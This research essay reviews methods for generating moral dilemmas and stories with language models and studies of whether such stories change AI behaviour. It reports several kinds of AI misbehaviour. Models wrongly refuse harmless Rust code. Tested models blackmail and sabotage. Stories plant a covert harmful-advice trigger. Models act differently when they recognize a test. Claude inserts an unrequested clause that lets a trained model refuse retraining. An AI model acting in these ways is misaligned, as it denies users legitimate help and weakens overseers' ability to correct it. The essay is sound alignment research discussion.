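Another approach is to choose the moral structure first and have a model fill in the details. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) starts with three questions that philosophers and psychologists have long studied: whether the harm is a means to the good result or only a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the person causes it or fails to prevent it. Each question has two answers, so every scenario has eight versions. GPT-4 filled in 50 scenarios, producing 400 dilemmas.

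In one version of a scenario, Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, but residents will lose it for a while. In another, they would lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction. In a third, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor does not stop it. Human participants found the harm less acceptable when it was a means to an end or when Noor could have avoided it, but whether she acted or failed to act made no clear difference.

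The researchers deliberately reused old conflicts with new facts in these dilemmas, because they wanted to know how known factors affect moral judgement. Even so, the parts needed careful checking. GPT-4 could not reliably tell a means from a side effect when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had to generate them separately and supervise that stage. If a model blurs such a distinction, two cases meant to differ morally may end up morally the same.

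*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used a looser method. The researchers gave a model some moral principles and asked for a short dilemma with several people whose interests conflict, limits such as laws or deadlines, and no obviously correct answer. Three models wrote 600 dilemmas, and the researchers kept 60. They also asked for generic names and places, to avoid references to particular cultures. This is reasonable for a controlled test, but it would remove the cultural details that make some moral cases rare.

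The largest collection comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs, about 3% of the nearly 5.5 million possible. For each pair, three models then wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values, plus two versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

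Random pairing can bring together values that nobody would think of comparing, so it is better suited to finding new conflicts than a template built around known conflicts. But not every pair produces a new conflict. In one scenario, which sets responsible creativity against moral instruction, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no condemnation. People have argued about that kind of fiction for centuries. The collection also has gaps, because the models refused to write many scenarios on sensitive topics.

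### One cell of a grid

Both approaches resemble a grid, in which a writer lists the options for several factors and a program combines them. With ten options for each of four factors, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, or cells. Here are three of the ten options for each:

| Factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Role | nurse; interpreter; landlord |
| Duty | protect a relative; report someone's words exactly; keep a promise to the dead |
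| Constraint | must decide within an hour; nobody can check the work; the choice will become public |
| Missing knowledge | who is to blame; what a speaker meant; whether the harm has already happened |

A grid reaches rare combinations because the program, not the model, chooses them. Suppose only one author in 20 would pick each of four particular options. If each author's four choices were independent, about one story in 160,000 would contain all four options, and a low temperature or preference training could make that combination even rarer in a model's output. A grid of 10,000 cells includes it once, as it does every other combination.

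Consider the interpreter who must report someone's words exactly, whose work nobody can check, and who does not know what the speaker meant. Written out, the cell might become this situation:

An old man and an interpreter are the last two speakers of a mountain language. The old man testifies in a dispute over a pasture and dies that night. His evidence depends on a verb that can mean "we own" or "we look after". His grandchildren keep the land if he meant "own", but a poorer village may graze its sheep there if he meant "look after". The court has a recording, but only the interpreter can understand it.

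An interpreter may be tempted to bend a translation for people she pities, and common moral rules tell her to be honest. This case differs from that familiar conflict because her duty to be accurate depends on a standard that she has the power to change. Words normally get their meanings from how a community uses them, and she is now the whole community. She could tell the court that the verb is ambiguous, but the court would then ask which meaning is more likely, and no other speaker could correct her. Her answer would partly settle what the word means as well as report it.

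This conflict is plausibly new, although a well-read critic might know an earlier story about it. It isn't yet a new judgement, because the situation does not show what she should do or why. The grid also supplied only part of the conflict. The four options specify neither a dying language nor an ambiguous verb, and a less careful elaboration of the same cell could have produced an ordinary story about a dishonest interpreter.

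The number of cells also overstates the moral novelty. If changing the role changes only the facts, the 10,000 cells contain at most 1,000 different conflicts. If the constraint also does no more than make the choice more urgent, they contain at most 100. Writing out more cells may bring diminishing returns. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which reviews research on the diversity of model outputs, describes a study in which each additional model-written essay added less diversity than the one before, and the decline was faster than for human essays.

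Letting the model pick its own cell would lose much of the advantage. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models choose story constraints from a list of 200, divided equally among events, characters, style and setting. The models picked style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints. When the instructions emphasized creativity, they chose events 19% less often and characters 29% less often than under basic instructions, but settings 36% more often. Moral conflicts usually arise from what characters do to one another, so a model trying to be creative may shift toward settings and away from the characters and events more likely to produce new conflicts.

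### Objections to building situations this way

The factors still come from human sources, but so does much of what human authors use. Le Guin took her conflict from earlier writers, and Shelley did not invent parenthood or scientific ambition. If a combination counts as new when a person makes it, the origin of its parts is no reason to deny that it is new when a program makes it. Forcing the combination also gets around language models' frequent failure to connect knowledge that came from different people.

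The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of factors. A grid cannot produce a consideration that nobody put into it. A writer in 1800 who listed duties to parents, children, spouses and strangers could have filled in every cell without asking what someone owes to a being he has manufactured. Adding that duty would change the grid, which is closer to what Boden meant by transformation. The problem is worse when the list comes from a model. The 3,307 values in the stress tests are ones Claude expressed, so a value it never expressed can't appear in any pair.

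A model may also resolve every case in the same way. Ten thousand situations would then illustrate one moral outlook, perhaps with a narrator who explains the lesson each time, as narrators in generated stories often do. Quality scores might not reveal this. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, one post-trained model had lost most of the base model's variety on contested topics, but an AI judge still preferred its answers on those topics in about 94% of comparisons with the base model.

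Using models from several companies would help somewhat. In the stress tests, the responses of 12 models differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. But these tendencies are consistent, so models from four companies might contribute four outlooks instead of one, which is still far fewer than humans have.

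A more direct solution is to make the resolution a fifth factor. Ten possible resolutions would turn the 10,000 situations into 100,000 stories, and the program would set whether the interpreter favours the grandchildren, favours the village or refuses to answer. The model would then have to write convincing stories around resolutions it would not normally produce. Its difficulty with villains and egoists suggests that some of these stories would be weak, so someone would need to check that each resolution is presented fairly.

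The remaining objection is that someone has to recognize the valuable cases. At 150 words each, even the 10,000 situations would come to 1.5 million words. The stress tests suggest a way to shorten the reading, which is to look for disagreement between models. For each scenario, a model scored every answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations

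If half of the models score 5 on one value and the other half score 2, the disagreement is at least 1.5, which the researchers counted as high. Three judging models checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for its models. They found by majority vote that all five answers broke the rules, or might have, in 5.1% of the scenarios on which the five models disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios. Many of these cases exposed contradictions or unclear wording in the rules, so disagreement can help locate situations that existing rules handle badly.

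Disagreement between models is still a crude filter. When asked for code that used "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, the larger models refused the request as dangerous, while the smaller ones correctly treated it as harmless. This disagreement came from a misunderstanding and had no moral interest. The filter also misses any case that every model gets wrong in the same way. It can give human readers a better set of cases to start with, but they must still decide which ones teach them something.

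### Why novelty is hard to measure

Many studies avoid that decision by measuring novelty automatically. A common method checks how many of a text's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, appear in an existing collection of texts. D K and Hatzel summarize two such studies with conflicting results. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu et al., 2025) found that professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models and that post-training lowered the models' scores considerably. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (Padmakumar et al., 2025) found that post-training raised novelty above the average for human writers.

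Both results could be correct, because the two studies measure slightly different things. Padmakumar and colleagues' measure also takes quality into account, so a model can score higher by writing better even if its wording becomes no more original. Their human baseline was an average, whereas Lu and colleagues compared models with professionals.

Neither would settle whether a story is morally new. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and although most make no sense, it is easy to write one that no corpus contains. "The nurse in the mustard cardigan reported her brother" may well include several. But an author could also express a new judgement in ordinary phrases. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan et al., 2025) warns against using n-gram novelty as a stand-in for creativity because it does not match experts' evaluations.

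Wording can even become more varied while content becomes less varied, as in the OLMo models that told similar stories in many different words. Shypula and colleagues also found that preference training made the vocabulary and sentence structure of creative writing more varied.

Measures of meaning avoid some of these problems, but they usually represent a whole story as a single point in a numerical space. A story about a nurse who reports her brother would probably be far from one about a starship medic who does the same. Two hospital stories that differ only in whether the nurse confesses might be close together, although the moral difference is greater. Training a model to write stories that are far apart may therefore reward changes of setting. The sea spirits and the bear prince in Chung and colleagues' examples would fit this explanation, though a few examples cannot confirm it.

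Testing for new conflicts requires comparing stories without regard to their settings, for example by using readers' descriptions of each story's moral problem. New judgements are harder to test for, because the story has to change how a reader thinks. Researchers could ask people to judge several related cases before and after reading a story and to explain any change. After reading about Omelas, for example, someone might begin to distinguish between refusing to benefit from a wrong and doing something to stop it. A manipulative story could also change a reader's mind, so to show insight, the reader's new reasons would have to make sense of cases the story never mentioned.

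## Whether generated stories can teach values

It is hard to test whether a story has given a reader new moral insight. When the reader is a language model, researchers can at least train it on stories and measure whether its behavior changes. Several experiments have found that it does. Whether it matters that the stories leave out rare moral cases depends on what the developer wants them to teach.

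### Two aims

Sometimes the developer already knows which disposition the model should have. "Don't blackmail people to avoid being shut down" is easy to write down, and stories can show it in many settings. Other times, the developer hopes stories will convey moral knowledge that nobody has written down as a rule. Readers of the nurse stories might come to sense when taking the blame for someone is generous and when it only lets the real problem continue, without being able to state the difference.

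Lost coverage does less harm to the first aim. If the lesson is honesty, it hardly matters if no story has the nurse take the blame for her brother, because plenty of other stories can show honesty. The developer can also compare the model's behaviour with the written disposition and order more stories where it falls short. For the second aim, a rare story may be the only source of the knowledge, and a developer who has never come across that knowledge cannot test for it or notice its loss.

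In practice, the aims overlap, because even a written disposition has to extend to cases its writers did not foresee. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the constitution is part of an effort to train Claude to reason about values in new situations.

A model trained on generated stories has also been trained on a great deal of human fiction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes a researcher who thinks that training on human text gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. A model may therefore have learned something about a situation that the generated stories leave out. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on its original training data wherever its safety training has a gap, and much of what it learned about AI characters from that data comes from science fiction in which they behave badly.

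### What Anthropic's stories changed

In the first of Anthropic's experiments, a base model wrote the stories. Its prompt contained the constitution, then a note that Claude had written fiction about superintelligent AI and that one of these stories followed. Post-training makes stories more alike, so using a base model may have made these somewhat less alike, although every AI in them had to embody the constitution.

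A later set of about 12,000 stories portrayed AI characters with what the researchers call good mental health. The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes what goes on in their minds. The researchers tested the trained models in fictional situations where a model could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Models trained on both the stories and documents about the constitution misbehaved 1.3 to 3 times less often than models trained on the documents alone.

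Kutasov and colleagues do not know which ingredient made the difference. They believe the emphasis on psychological health helped, but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. If so, the range of moral situations in the stories mattered little for this purpose.

Their experiments with chat transcripts give a better idea of when training carries over to new situations:

| Examples added to the training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
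|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists temptation in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In one of the advice transcripts, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences cut more of the network without human approval. Training on such conversations, which look nothing like the tests, worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best result on overall misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, where training on the similar dilemmas brought no reduction. Documents about the constitution, combined with good chat examples, improved every measure in a lighter version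 of the audit, and the gains persisted through reinforcement learning. These audit results do not isolate the stories' contribution.

Most of the benefit of the advice transcripts depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the models misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Such rewriting suits the first aim very well but is risky for the second, because it may remove the judgements that the constitution's writers had not thought of.

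Lindsey (2026), who writes from inside the same company, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' results support this. As well as finding that the test-like dilemmas failed to carry over, they found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

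Training seems to generalize better when developers can say exactly what is wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on larger models. All ten failures already had public tests, so this too is evidence about the first aim. None of these results shows that a model learned something about morality that its developers could not have told it.

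### How few stories it takes

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested what happens when generated text about AI makes up only about 1% of a corpus. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on web text. Some of the models also received generated documents in which AI systems behave well or badly. These included science fiction passages and film plots, along with news articles and research papers. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The percentages show how often the models chose the bad one:

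| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover and lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on web text alone. But the uncovered scenarios still concerned familiar risks such as deception and power-seeking. The documents also mixed fiction with other genres, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the stories.

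Removing discussion of AI from the web text made the models choose better. So when developers can specify the disposition they want, covering a wide range of human writing may be a disadvantage, at least on a subject where so much of that writing is about machines that turn against people.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) looks at stories with only human characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short generated stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

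So a pattern found in 1.7% of stories can change a model's behaviour, which suggests that what a collection leaves out matters too. If an assistant has the nurse take the blame in 2% of its stories, 6,000 stories would still contain about 120 examples, but a case that occurs once in 10,000 would probably be missing. The 100 stories also taught the same lesson, and none of the other stories contradicted it because nobody in those stories insulted the adviser. A rare moral judgement would usually be outnumbered by stories that judge similar situations differently.

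Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to the second aim, because the lesson in its stories is implicit. In each of 4,000 stories, an adviser either helped someone with a spreadsheet or comforted someone in distress. The advice was good in both kinds of story, but the advisers' body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets and liked giving comfort. One adviser's fingers "paused mid-keystroke" when someone asked about a spreadsheet. When researchers later made the model choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time, compared with 66% after stories whose advisers seemed to have the opposite preferences. Stories can therefore convey an attitude that no character expresses in words. But the researchers chose the attitude in advance and repeated it in thousands of stories, whereas a human author's unusual insight may appear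 in only one.

The model also adopts traits and views more readily from some characters than from others. When helpful and dismissive characters had different quirks, the model showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When the stories were about whether to prioritize future generations or people alive today, the model moved towards whichever view the researchers had given to characters from elite universities. The only sign of a character's university was an object such as a Yale sweatshirt.

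If this holds for ordinary fiction, many stories about rare moral cases would teach an assistant less than their number suggests, because their central characters are deserters, thieves or people bent on revenge. However, the stories in these experiments had no real plot, and a well-told novel might get a reader or a model to learn from a character quite unlike them.

### A direct test

None of these experiments compares generated stories with a matched set of human ones. Tice and colleagues come closest, but the human writing they removed and the generated writing they added differed in content as well as origin.

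To compare human and generated stories directly, researchers would commission new stories from many writers, since a model may have memorized published ones. Readers would describe the moral problems in each story, and researchers would group these descriptions to find the rare problems. They would set some of the rare problems aside for testing and remove every story containing those problems from the training data. Three copies of one base model would then each train on a different set: human stories, generated stories, or half of each. The sets should match in story length, genre, number of tokens, and how closely their characters resemble an assistant. A fourth copy would train on no stories, and all four would go through the same post-training.

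The test cases must differ in kind from the training cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a program that learns to recognize forks. Testing it on a similar fork from a familiar angle reveals much less than testing it on a two-pronged wooden fork seen through a glass table. By the same reasoning, a story about a vet whose sister steals antibiotics would be a poor test for a model trained on the nurse's story.

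Scoring the responses would be difficult because people seldom agree on the answer to a rare moral case. Panels with different outlooks could judge whether each response recognizes what makes the case unusual and gives reasons that hold up in related cases, without knowing how the model was trained. If they approved 60% of the responses from the model trained on generated stories and 70% from the one trained on human stories, researchers would need about 350 cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer might be enough if every model answered the same cases. Finding several hundred rare moral problems would probably be the most expensive part of the study.

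If models trained on the human and mixed sets did better on the rare cases but not on common ones, lost coverage would be the likely reason. If all three models did equally well, the missing cases would matter less than the lossy-copy argument implies, at least for learning to handle unfamiliar problems. The test would not show whether a model can learn the insight in a single story. Testing that would require leaving a few rare stories in one set and checking whether the model applies their lessons elsewhere.

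Good written answers would also not guarantee good conduct. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that no developer can test a model in every situation, and that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. The study should therefore include tasks in which the model has to act without being told that there is a moral problem.

### Mixing human and generated stories

Even without such a study, developers have a reasonable case for using both kinds of story. Human fiction can supply rare cases that a post-trained model seldom produces, while a model can write as many stories about a chosen disposition as a developer needs. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that the generated part can be small, since most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only during the final 10% of the base model's training. A developer could therefore add targeted stories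 late and keep the range of the human corpus.

A model could also multiply the rare cases. Suppose an editor selects 200 human stories, each with a different rare moral problem, and a model writes 49 variations on each. The resulting 10,000 stories contain each problem 50 times. In a random sample of the same size, a problem that occurs in one of every 10,000 stories would appear once on average, and often not at all.

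The variations may lose what made the originals worth selecting. Generated stories leave their protagonists' choices morally ambivalent less often than human-written stories do, even when the prompts come from human stories. If all 49 variations had the nurse confess and learn her lesson, only the original would end differently. A developer could reduce this risk by specifying different endings, discarding variations that miss the original's point, and giving the human originals more weight in training.

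The more serious objection is that whoever writes the prompts decides which cases the stories include. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe Claude's constitution as a 20,000-word document that plays a direct role in training. In Anthropic's process for generating documents, Claude lists document types, divides them into several thousand subtypes and writes examples of each. The instructions call for varied tones, including criticism of the constitution, and forbid overused names such as Chen and Sarah. They also require that anything a document quotes from Claude be fully in line with the constitution, so a story in which Claude breaks a principle and turns out to be right is very unlikely to be accepted.

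Adding human stories does not remove this power, because someone has to select them, and the same person may write the prompts for the generated ones. A model may also make some of these choices. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to accept correction by its developers, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception to the prompts that he had not asked for, allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it received, and Lundqvist found the exception only when he investigated why. This is one user's anecdote, but it shows how one clause in a prompt can end up in every document made from it.

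Publishers and prize juries also decide which human stories people get to read, but there are many of them and they disagree, so one may accept a story that another rejected. A set of training stories may have a single gatekeeper. The one advantage of such a set is that its prompts are written down, so developers could publish them for outsiders to inspect. Developers could also let several groups with different moral outlooks nominate cases, and record which nominations were rejected and why.
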